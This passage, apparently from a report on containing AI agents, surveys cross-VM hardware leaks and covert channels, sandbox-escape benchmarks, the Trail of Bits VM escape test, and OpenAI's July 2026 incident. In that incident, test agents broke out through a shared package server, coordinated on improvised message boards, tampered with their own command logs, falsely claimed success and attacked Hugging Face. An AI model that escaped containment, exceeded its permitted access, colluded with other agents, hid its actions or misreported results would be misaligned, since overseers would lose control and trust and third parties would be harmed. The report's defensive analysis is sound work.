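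Earlier defences missed VMScape because Linux applied them when it switched between processes, and QEMU can start running after a VM exit without such a switch. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* describes the fix, which flushes the predictors after a guest has run and before QEMU runs. It also lists many more Intel processors as affected, including Alder Lake and later. Intel says in *VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing protections can deal with the problem.

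VUSec's *Training Solo* reports a much faster leak, up to 17 kilobytes a second on recent Intel processors. The data leaked from a kernel to a program running on it, not between guests, but the same project also found two hardware flaws that made guest-to-guest and guest-to-host attacks possible again.

Researchers have also begun to test processors systematically. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) reports 304 automated test campaigns, which took 88 machine-days and uncovered a leak between virtual machines on AMD's Zen 4. The paper also identifies a leak to which AMD had said its processors were immune.

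AMD corrected itself again in November 2026. It had said that Zen 5 processors were free of two flaws, one of them the Zen 4 leak from those tests, but now acknowledged that they had both, along with a third, CVE-2026-0004. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google had by then blocked attacks between virtual machines and on the host, and that neither company knew of any real attacks. A manufacturer's statement that a processor is unaffected seems to be weak evidence that the processor is safe from a flaw.

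SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reports that a flaw discovered in August 2026 in processors from the Chinese company Loongson may let code in a virtual machine read the host's data, including disk-encryption keys and password hashes. The flaw has no software fix, so owners of affected processors must replace them or turn off SMT.

### What a stolen secret is worth

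A leak lets an attacker in a guest infer what the host's memory contains, but not change that memory or take control of the host. Still, MITRE's *TID-208*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, lists a leak through speculative execution under virtual machine escape, alongside VMware flaws that let an attacker run code on the host.

Some leaked data can still give an attacker access. Whoever holds a web server's private key can impersonate the site, and a cloud access token works for anyone who presents it. With a password hash, the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password, the attacker must first guess passwords until one produces the same hash. *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) describes a September attack that obtained the administrator's hash on a Linux machine, though not across a virtual machine boundary. Leaks can also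 help with an ordinary escape. Hertogh and colleagues point out that reading the host's memory shows an attacker where the kernel keeps its data, locations that Linux randomizes to make memory flaws harder to exploit. Such a leak would raise p2 in the earlier formulas.

At a leak rate of one byte a second, an attacker who has found a 256-byte key can read it in a little over four minutes. Reading a hundred gigabytes of model weights would take more than 3,000 years at that rate, and about a century even at VMScape's. Operators should therefore worry most about keys and tokens. Keeping an agent's credentials outside its sandbox protects them better if the program that holds them also runs on a different processor.

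These attacks still take considerable skill, and in one controlled test an AI agent tried to use a hardware leak and failed. However, VUSec has published its code, so the next attacker could build on it.

### Agents that signal to each other

A covert channel differs from the attacks above, in which the victim leaks data unwittingly, because both sides cooperate. One guest varies how busy a shared part of the processor is, and the other measures the effect. Two sub-agents in separate sandboxes could in principle exchange messages this way with no network between them.

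Published leak speeds vary enormously. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) reported about 0.2 bits a second between virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. *Hello from the Other Side* (Maurice, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reported more than 45 kilobytes a second on the same cloud, over a channel that carried a remote login session. The improvement came largely from better use of the cache and better error correction, so the older figure is weak evidence of what the hardware allowed. Both papers tested processors that are now old, and leaks on a current cloud could be slower or faster.

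The channel is faster and harder to close when the sender cooperates. In the attack on Google's cloud, finding the victim in memory took an average of 13.5 of the 14.2 hours. A cooperating sender makes that search unnecessary and can also repeat a message or add error-correcting codes. It can communicate through ordinary competition for a cache, without a processor flaw, so keeping guest memory out of the hypervisor's address space doesn't affect the channel.

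Careful programming does not prevent covert channels either. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) recommends constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on the secrets they handle, as a defense against side channels through features that divide cache and memory bandwidth among programs. This defense relies on the program's author wanting to keep the secret, so it does not stop the sender in a covert channel, who is leaking it deliberately.

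Core scheduling may also fail to separate sub-agents. It keeps guests from different trust groups off the same core, but a cloud provider would normally put all of one customer's guests in the same group. A company that wants its own sub-agents kept apart has to ask for stricter separation than this default.

Agents could cause trouble with little bandwidth. A 500-byte description of a sandbox flaw takes about eight minutes to send at one byte a second. But the two agents have to be on the same machine and agree on a code. Many also have an easier route through a shared service, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026. An operator should close those routes before spending money on the hardware.

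### What the defences cost

Published estimates of the performance lost to these defences are vague. Hertogh and colleagues call the loss from turning SMT off significant and the loss from strict core scheduling major, but give no percentages. The loss depends on the workload, because two programs sharing a core rarely get twice as much done as one.

| Defence | What it leaves exposed | Published cost |
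|---|---|---|
| Flushing predictors before QEMU runs | Hardware that two guests use at the same moment | About 1% in typical use |
| Core scheduling | The host, and guests in the same trusted group | No figure, but cheaper than turning SMT off |
| Turning SMT off | Caches that several cores share, and anything not flushed between turns | "Significant" |
| Keeping guest memory out of the hypervisor's address space | The hypervisor's own data | Low |
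| Separate cores for the host and each guest | Caches and memory that several cores share | Unknown with more than one guest |
| Separate physical machines | The network and shared services | The unused capacity of each machine |

The 1% figure comes from *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, a report on the small news site Linux Adictos, so operators should measure the overhead on their own machines. The separate-core design is a research system called Quarantine, which runs every privileged operation on a core that no guest can use. It stops leaks within a core, including L1TF, but its designers did not report how it performs with several virtual machines.

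Keeping memory out of reach seems to offer the best trade-off here, since it protected Amazon's customers from an attack that flushing and core scheduling did not stop. The hard part is deciding which memory to hide. Google's version, address space isolation, lets KVM run most of the time without sensitive data in its address space and switches to the full address space only when necessary. Google installed it on its L1TF-vulnerable machines after the attack. For covert channels, only the measure in the last row of the table removes the shared hardware.

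Flushing adds more overhead under nested virtualization because a single exit from L2 can cause many more exits. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-40300*, the record of the VMScape fix, the overhead is highest for workloads that often switch between the hypervisor and its VMM.

L1 and L2 also run on the same virtual processors, so they share caches and predictors, and the provider sees both as one customer. Protecting L1's secrets from L2 is therefore largely up to L1. Linux does not turn on its VMScape fix when it runs inside a guest because, according to the kernel documentation, nested hypervisors "should already" be flushing the predictors to protect themselves. A company running agents in L2 should check that assumption.

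L1 also depends on L0 for information about the processor. For the AMD flaws of November 2026, Google told customers, including those running a hypervisor inside a virtual machine, to patch their guest kernels, wait for Google to update the processor details that each virtual machine receives, and then stop and start the machine. Restarting only the guest's operating system was not enough, and The Hacker News noted that Google did not explain how to tell when the update had arrived. Until the update arrives, L1 can have the patched kernel installed but its fix switched off.

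### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine protects a guest from a hostile host, whereas all of the defences above protect a host and its other guests from a hostile guest. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts the guest's memory and keeps a table of each page's owner, so that even the hypervisor cannot read or alter the memory. The processor can also sign an attestation report, which the customer can use to check what software the virtual machine started with. A company might use SEV-SNP to keep model weights secret from the cloud provider whose servers it rents.

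It does not stop an agent inside the virtual machine from attacking outwards. It can also make the agent harder to watch, because it prevents anyone from inspecting the machine's memory from outside, which gave the NIST researchers their best evidence of an attack.

Two attacks published in November 2026 showed that SEV-SNP could also fail to protect a guest from a malicious hypervisor, which is its purpose. *Mior*, from ETH Zurich, interferes with the table of page owners while the processor is setting it up, leaving part of it unprotected. *Mior* (2026) reports that a malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential guest's memory or forge its attestation report. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the server's BIOS and have a device such as a graphics card. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the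 memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a single Zen 5 processor whose BIOS the researchers had modified.

Skyfall (CVE-2026-40671) is closer to the leaks in the rest of this section. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover a confidential guest's data from traces left in the processor's cache. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine, although they had altered its kernel to pause at the right moment. AMD lists firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. It planned to send server makers the remaining updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December.

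Mior's discoverers point out that it gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, which already have to trust their host. Both attacks matter for containment only when an agent has already escaped and taken over the hypervisor. Confidential computing would then be the last protection for the other guests on the machine. Skyfall would suit such an agent better, because Mior also requires changes to the BIOS.

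Confidential computing adds trusted code, some of which guests can reach. Intel's version, TDX, puts a software module between the hypervisor and its guests. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) identifies a speculative-execution flaw through which a malicious guest might be able to read that module's memory one bit at a time. Like nesting, confidential computing strengthens one boundary but gives an attacker inside a guest more code to attack.

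*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) needs no graphics card or modified BIOS. It breaks SEV-SNP's protection against tampering through software alone, using the part of AMD's processors that tracks the stack, a program's working memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) needs much more physical access, because the attacker must fit a small circuit board between a server and its memory. The board discards some writes, and the guest carries on with old data that still decrypts correctly. AMD has declined to fix an earlier attack on the memory connection because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). An agent that can only run code could not install such a board, but a dishonest employee of the data centre could.

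## Controlled tests of AI agents against sandboxes

Controlled tests can measure how often a serious escape attempt succeeds, because researchers put an agent in a sandbox, tell it to get out and record every result. The public record of escapes cannot show this, because nobody counts the attempts that fail. In 2026, the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench tested many models on containers with known flaws, and the security company Trail of Bits tested one model on virtual machines with no added flaws.

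### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford released a benchmark of 18 container escape tasks, described in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). In each task, the agent has a command line inside a container, usually with administrator rights there, and must read a short secret string, called a flag, from a file on the machine that runs the container. That machine is itself a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside a sandbox.

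The researchers planted a weakness in each container that people already knew how to exploit. Some are setup mistakes, such as giving the container control of the Docker software that manages it. Others are old flaws in the kernel or in the programs that start containers. The researchers tell the agent to escape but don't tell it which weakness is present. Nobody monitors the agent, so it doesn't need to hide its attempts.

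A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5, based on how long a specialist with reference material would take. Two other experts rated them independently, and the three ratings for each task were within two points of each other.

| Level | Kind of weakness | Tasks | Specialist's time | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obvious misconfiguration | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Nearly 100% |
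| 2 | Well-known weakness | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | Specific flaw, or several steps | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
| 4 | Complex published flaw | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% |
| 5 | Kernel flaw or sophisticated flaw in container software | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% |

Nine models had five runs at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run. Many runs cost only about a dollar. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Opus 4.5 in 49%. The table's figures for levels 1 and 2 follow from these totals. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, at 16%.

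The zeros at levels 4 and 5 are weaker evidence than they look, because each model had only about 25 runs at those levels. A model with an 11% chance of success on each run would fail all 25 about one time in twenty.

The scores also reflect both a model's skill and its willingness to attempt an escape. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its runs, although it is newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in its training may have made it a less capable agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and about 46% of all its runs contained some form of refusal, often a demand for proof of authorization. Such refusals are not a reliable safeguard, because an attacker who controls the instructions may find a way around them.

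An operator also should not rely on an agent's own account of what it did. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Whether a group of sub-agents would do better than a single long run depends on the task. On some tasks, the successful runs all used about the same number of tokens, which suggests that the task requires a minimum amount of work and that a longer run helps more than extra attempts. On others, the successful runs varied widely in length, so many short attempts might work just as well.

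The researchers also tried telling the agent which weakness was present. With this hint, Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks, while GPT-5 hardly improved. A sub-agent that finds a flaw and reports it to the others gives them a similar hint, which could help some models a lot.

### Newer models and broken sandboxes

In its March summary, AISI expected models to progress from common misconfigurations to harder flaws, and they did so within two months. Marchand and colleagues tested five newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five runs, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement in the strongest models.

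| Model | Failed runs out of 90 | Failures in which the agent had broken its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Mythos Preview's 14 failures correspond to a success rate of about 84%, compared with 49% for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than five months earlier. The same paper elsewhere gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 56%, perhaps because it leaves out runs interrupted by errors. The newer models had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as the older ones, so some of the improvement may come from the larger budget.

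A sandbox was broken when a destructive attack made the container or virtual machine stop responding, leaving the agent unable to do anything more. The researchers counted these runs as failures by the agent because a crash in a working system would attract attention. That is reasonable for measuring the risk of an unnoticed takeover, but it understates how often an agent can do damage. Of the 75 crashes across the five newer models, 18 took down the whole virtual machine, which would also have stopped any other containers running there.

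### From benchmark scores to a value for p1

The benchmark measures how often an agent exploits a weakness that is certain to exist. The chance p1 of getting through an inner layer also depends on how often real sandboxes have such a weakness. If w is the chance that one exists and e is the chance that the agent exploits it, then

p1 = w · e

If one container in twenty has a weakness and Mythos Preview's rate is 0.84, p1 is 0.042. In a container that has a weakness, p1 is 0.84, and the outer layer has to supply nearly all the protection. A different mix of easy and hard tasks would give a different value of e.

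Careful configuration and quick patching reduce w, but even people who work in security make mistakes. While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended escape routes. Two bypassed the container's isolation because the agent could log in to the virtual machine over the network with the machine's default credentials. The other two used a different kernel flaw from the one the researchers had planted. The researchers closed all four, but an operator who doesn't read agents' transcripts for unexpected escapes might never notice such a gap.

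Lists of forbidden commands are a weaker kind of inner layer. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system in which a language model proposed ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub and tested them in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. An operator should probably assume that such a list adds almost no protection against a capable agent.

Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. SandboxEscapeBench uses this arrangement for safety, but it does not test the hypervisor, because the agents' task ended once they escaped the container into the virtual machine.

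### Mythos Preview against a patched sandbox

In its system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that outside partners tested an early version on a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. The model found no new way out, though the partners found it highly capable of escaping through known flaws and misconfigurations. Its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound.

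Anthropic also describes a test in which a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape and message the researcher. The model gained broad internet access from a computer meant to reach only a few services, then sent the message. It also posted its method on obscure public websites without being asked. It showed no ability to reach its own weights or any internal system.

### The Trail of Bits test

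Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 experiment on a more ordinary target. Researcher Artem Dinaburg, who had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, told it to escape from the kind of QEMU/KVM virtual machine that Dinaburg would normally use as a sandbox. The host was Dinaburg's development computer, which ran Debian 12, an older release. As in SandboxEscapeBench, the agent had to read a flag on the host.

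Dinaburg updated the system after each success and later tried Firecracker, the small VMM from Amazon.

| Target | Time | Result | Flaws the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | About an hour | Host locked up; flag not read | Januscape |
| Latest Debian 12 kernel | Not stated | Escape | Two published flaws in libslirp |
| Newest QEMU and libslirp, with QEMU cut down to the features in use | About 12 hours | Escape | Three zero-days and one flaw not yet fixed in Debian's kernel |
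| Firecracker | Not stated | Host locked up; no escape | Linux kernel flaws with fixes available |

Trail of Bits counts the first row as an escape, but the agent only crashed the host. It had built its own attack on Januscape, the KVM nesting flaw from July. Dinaburg had no doubt that the attack would have worked after further revision. But Kim's public code could already crash a host, so the crash alone does not show that the agent could have taken control. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* says that the agent exploited the flaw but does not mention the crash.

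With the kernel updated, the agent turned to libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to a network. It combined two flaws there to read and write memory on the host. Debian 12 still shipped a version with both. One was catalogued as CVE-2026-9539. The developers had fixed the other without labelling it a security problem, so anyone who tracked only official advisories would have missed it. An agent can find such flaws by reading the developers' changes.

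Dinaburg then replaced QEMU and libslirp with their developers' latest code, leaving out the QEMU features the virtual machine did not need. The agent worked for about 12 hours and started a great many sub-agents. It escaped using one flaw in QEMU's emulated interrupt hardware, one in libslirp and two in KVM's shadow paging code. By the time of the report, developers had fixed both KVM flaws in their latest code. Trail of Bits had reported the other two, but neither had been fixed.

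Hypervisors now use shadow paging mainly for nested guests, and the Januscape crash shows that Dinaburg's host had nested virtualization enabled. Disabling nested virtualization would have prevented the initial crash and might also have prevented the last escape, but Trail of Bits does not report trying this.

Some of the agent's attempts failed for reasons that are useful to anyone building a sandbox. It found a way to overwrite files through the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux tool that restricts what each program can access, blocked that service from the files the agent needed. It found a memory flaw in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it because the virtual machine had no display. It also tried to read the host's memory through hardware flaws, but the leak was too unreliable to use, even though Dinaburg had turned off the host's protections against those flaws.

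### How far one machine can be trusted as evidence

The agent ran on the host and sent commands into the virtual machine. Dinaburg chose this setup because failed attempts were likely to crash the virtual machine, and planned to check any final attack for cheating. But the setup let the agent see details that an attacker inside a guest would have to guess or infer, such as which protections were off. An attacker in a commercial cloud would usually know less about the host, because the provider may have modified its software. A company that runs agents on a standard Linux distribution benefits less from this secrecy, because attackers can easily get the same public software and practice on it.

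The missing hardware protections probably mattered less. They made the host easier to attack in one way, but the agent gave up on that approach, and none of the four flaws it finally used was in the hardware.

Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer whenever the agent crashed it. An agent in a cloud would not normally get this help, and a host that kept crashing would draw attention. The Januscape and Firecracker results would both count as failures under SandboxEscapeBench's scoring rule, but they would still be serious for a cloud provider.

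The comparison with Firecracker is the weakest part of the experiment. Trail of Bits calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target" but does not say how long the agent had or whether it had the same budget. Dinaburg thought the agent might have escaped with more time. If each result is treated as a single trial, the success against the rebuilt QEMU gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true success rate, and the failure against Firecracker gives 0% to 97.5%. The good reasons to expect Firecracker to be harder to escape come from its design, mainly that it has far fewer devices to attack, rather than from this test.

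The main result stands despite these objections, because a single working escape is enough to show that an AI agent can find unknown flaws in standard virtualization software and combine them into an attack within a day, with very little human direction. The experiment also strongly supports the warning about slow distributions, because in every attempt the agent used flaws that developers had already fixed. It makes a very small p2 hard to justify for a capable agent that runs unattended for many hours in an ordinary QEMU virtual machine, although it does not give a value for p2.

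### Did only the default configuration fail?

Trail of Bits concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed, introducing the result with "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

Other engineers replied that the test had shown that default configurations were weak, not virtual machines in general. Debian 12 was behind on fixes, the network library was a convenience that a secure system could replace, and the agent had not escaped the one design built for security. On this view, people should choose a smaller VMM, remove whatever the guest does not need, and use the same AI tools to find the remaining flaws.

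The rebuilt QEMU counts against this reply, because it was newer and smaller than the default and the agent still escaped. But it was minimal only by QEMU's standards, since it still emulated old PC hardware and used libslirp. The Debian kernel underneath also lacked a fix that already existed. The experiment therefore shows that trimming QEMU was not enough, but not whether a small VMM on a fully patched kernel would have contained the agent.

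A smaller VMM still leaves the host kernel exposed. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* points out that Firecracker has a smaller device model but gives guests access to KVM in the host kernel. Edera sells a competing hypervisor, so it benefits from this argument, but the Firecracker crash supports it. So does PwnEscape, whose discoverers reported taking full control of a Firecracker host. Minimal designs have now failed, though no agent escaped from one in these controlled tests.

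Edera warns that Kata Containers uses QEMU as its default VMM, so switching from a container to Kata does not guarantee a small set of devices.

Evidence on hardened targets in general is more favourable to defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular says the newer model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

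Irregular sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were poor below the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra solved more of the hard ones (39%) than the medium ones (30%). One of Astra's successes also shows the value of a second layer of defense. Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code, but the test had the browser's sandbox switched off. A complete attack on an ordinary user would have needed another flaw to escape that sandbox.

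AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides further evidence of general skill. Both models broke into a simulated company network with no planted route in every completed run. However, the models' safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching GPT-6.2 Astra and that a setup error gave it a head start.

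On balance, Trail of Bits is right about the virtual machines most people would set up by following ordinary instructions, and the reply is right that the choice of software and settings still matters a great deal. For an operator choosing a sandbox today, the disagreement is small, because both sides would reject a stock QEMU installation on a slowly updated distribution.

Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can run, starting each task in a clean environment and actively monitoring what happens. The escape from the rebuilt QEMU took about 12 hours, so a one-hour limit would have interrupted it, unless the agent could save its notes and continue in the next session. A time limit seems to help much less against a known weakness, since most successful runs by the older models in SandboxEscapeBench took fewer than 25 messages.

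### No test varied the depth

None of these tests varied the number of nested layers. SandboxEscapeBench always places one container in one virtual machine and scores only the escape from the container. Dinaburg's agent faced one virtual machine on a physical computer. The results give some evidence about individual layers, but they cannot show whether a second layer multiplies the protection or fails along with the first.

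A suitable experiment would test the same agent, with the same budget, against the inner layer alone, the outer layer alone and both together. Suppose it escaped from the inner layer in 40% of runs and from the outer layer in 30%. If the layers failed independently, it would escape from both in about 12%. A result close to 30% would suggest that the methods that defeated the outer layer usually defeated the inner one too. Several dozen runs of each kind could distinguish these cases, and at 12 hours or less per run, a large laboratory could afford them.

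Planting flaws would make the success rates high enough to measure, but much of the result would depend on which flaws the researchers planted. If they planted the same flaw in both layers, they would be setting c themselves. To learn how often real layers share a flaw, they would have to use current software without planted flaws, as Trail of Bits did, and accept that many runs would fail.

Such an experiment should also record which layer each crash occurs in. Every time Mythos Preview failed in SandboxEscapeBench, it had broken the sandbox, and an agent that has to defeat two layers has two chances to break something. If each attack has a 15% chance of crashing its layer, about 28% of agents that know a way through both layers will cause a crash. Even a second layer that the agent can defeat could therefore give the operator another chance to notice the attack, but only if someone investigates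 crashes before restarting the machine.

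## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The incident involved far more agents than the controlled tests did and lasted for days, though nobody planned it as an experiment on isolation.

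OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, each published a detailed account of the incident on 26 August. OpenAI's account is a technical report, and METR's is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's three investigators, one of them from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

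### The test environment

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a flag. Each run had its own container inside what OpenAI calls a parent virtual machine, which is one of the five arrangements described earlier.

OpenAI set the network limits separately from the container. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they often needed software packages, so they could contact Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network. All of these sandboxes shared Artifactory, and until early July many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

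OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves came from that group. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for another way to get a passing score.

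### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first file to Artifactory | – |
| 12–13 May | Left notes there for other agents, who found them | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team saw the notes and the internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | Traced an alert to the evaluation but let it continue |
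| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Found the takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | – |
| 9 July | Gained administrator control of parent virtual machines | – |
| 10 July | Found 14 Hugging Face credentials in public data and shared them | – |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private data | – |
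| 16–17 July | – | Learned that Hugging Face had been attacked and asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over a machine in OpenAI's research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | – | Linked its agents to the attack, blocked the evaluation and cut network access |

The message boards began almost by accident. On 8 May, an agent in training could not reach the Google Drive files it needed. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a file there asking whether anyone had the data it was missing.

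The attack on Hugging Face also grew out of attempts to finish a task. METR found that the agents worked out within hours how to calculate their flags, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about this scorer. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Unlike the agents in SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers had told to escape, these agents left their sandboxes only to get a better score.

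At Hugging Face, the agents uploaded datasets that made the company's servers reveal credentials and later run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one container to having administrator-level access across several clusters, largely by using credentials they found.

### Which boundaries held

| Boundary | Did it hold? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Container around each run | No | Agents took control of the virtual machine outside it |
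| Parent virtual machine | Yes, on OpenAI's account | No recorded escape to the physical host |
| Outbound network controls | Only against direct connections | Agents went through Artifactory |
| Package service (Artifactory) | No | Agents exploited several zero-days, and also exchanged messages without needing a flaw |
| Worker node in OpenAI's cluster | No | Agents used a published Linux kernel flaw |
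| Modal, an outside cloud provider | Yes | Agents controlled one customer's container but not the platform |

OpenAI describes two agents that independently escaped their containers on 9 July and gained administrator rights in the parent virtual machine. The true number was probably much higher, because METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had tampered with the record of their own commands, using methods that required escaping the container first. The tampering METR found was small in scale, but it shows why operators should keep logs where agents cannot reach them.

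OpenAI's report describes no escape from a virtual machine to its physical host. One entry for 19 July mentions "actual host kernel exploitation", but "host" there means the worker node, a machine in a Kubernetes cluster. The agents had escaped from a container that shared the node's kernel. The node was probably a virtual machine itself, in which case the cloud provider's hypervisor still separated the agents from the hardware.

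Some agents seem to have looked for a way through the hypervisor. METR reproduces a message in which one agent splits a list of virtual devices with another, apparently so they could search the devices' code for flaws. But this was a side project for agents that already had an easier route to the internet, so the virtual machine's success is only modest evidence of its strength. A determined attempt by all 1,200 communicating agents would have been a much harder test.

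The network controls blocked the agent from connecting directly to the internet even after it had taken over its parent virtual machine, presumably because OpenAI enforced them somewhere the agent did not control. The agent then sent its requests through Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to contact and which had internet access.

Artifactory had several security flaws. Server-side request forgery flaws let agents make it send requests to other computers on their behalf. A flaw in how it renewed credentials gave them administrator rights in June. Another, in how it processed software packages, let them run code on the server in July and steal its key for signing credentials. A fourth, CVE-2026-66384, let them replace a trusted container image with their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped test the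 patches.

Artifactory ran in containers on a worker node whose kernel had not yet been patched for CVE-2026-53362, a recently published flaw. Agents adapted a public exploit for the flaw and took over the node. They also gained administrator control of the cluster. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Modal rents out cloud computers. One of its customers had left an application for hacking exercises open to anyone, and the agents took control of the container it ran in. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." The agents had little reason to attack that isolation, because the container already gave them a convenient base with full internet access.

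### How separate agents came to work together

Artifactory cached the packages that agents fetched, and every agent could see what the others had requested. Agents allowed to install packages could also create folders in the cache, and they wrote their messages as folder names. This required no software flaw and no covert channel through the processor. METR points out that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to hide users' activity from one another.

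On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each agent succeeds or fails independently, but agents on the board quickly shared what worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds then dropped other work to join in. METR examined 533 agents active on the board during this period and found that over 90% took part.

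The agents also shared their failures. One volunteered to test an action that might crash its own sandbox. When it did not report back, others warned the rest not to repeat the test. A crash normally ends an agent's attempt and teaches it nothing, but here it helped the group's search. Some agents recruited others for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks, choosing agents that had little budget left.

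Agents also passed knowledge from one run to another. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator control. The time limits and clean starting environments that Trail of Bits recommended do not work as intended if a shared service stores what earlier agents learned.

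Rebuilding the server did not stop agents from using it for messages. OpenAI erased the old message board on 6 July, and agents created a new one two days later. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some improvised collaboration. Copies of the model were therefore likely to try using the server for messages without first communicating with each other.

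This collaboration was often clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work and made confident predictions that were wrong. During the period METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much the coordination had helped them towards one. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but they did enough damage to make the average agent's behaviour a poor guide to the risk.

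### Warnings before the attack

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses that OpenAI staff had seen both the messages and the internet access by late May. On 27 June, responders investigated an alert about agents scanning the research network. They found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, but advised that the run did not need to stop.

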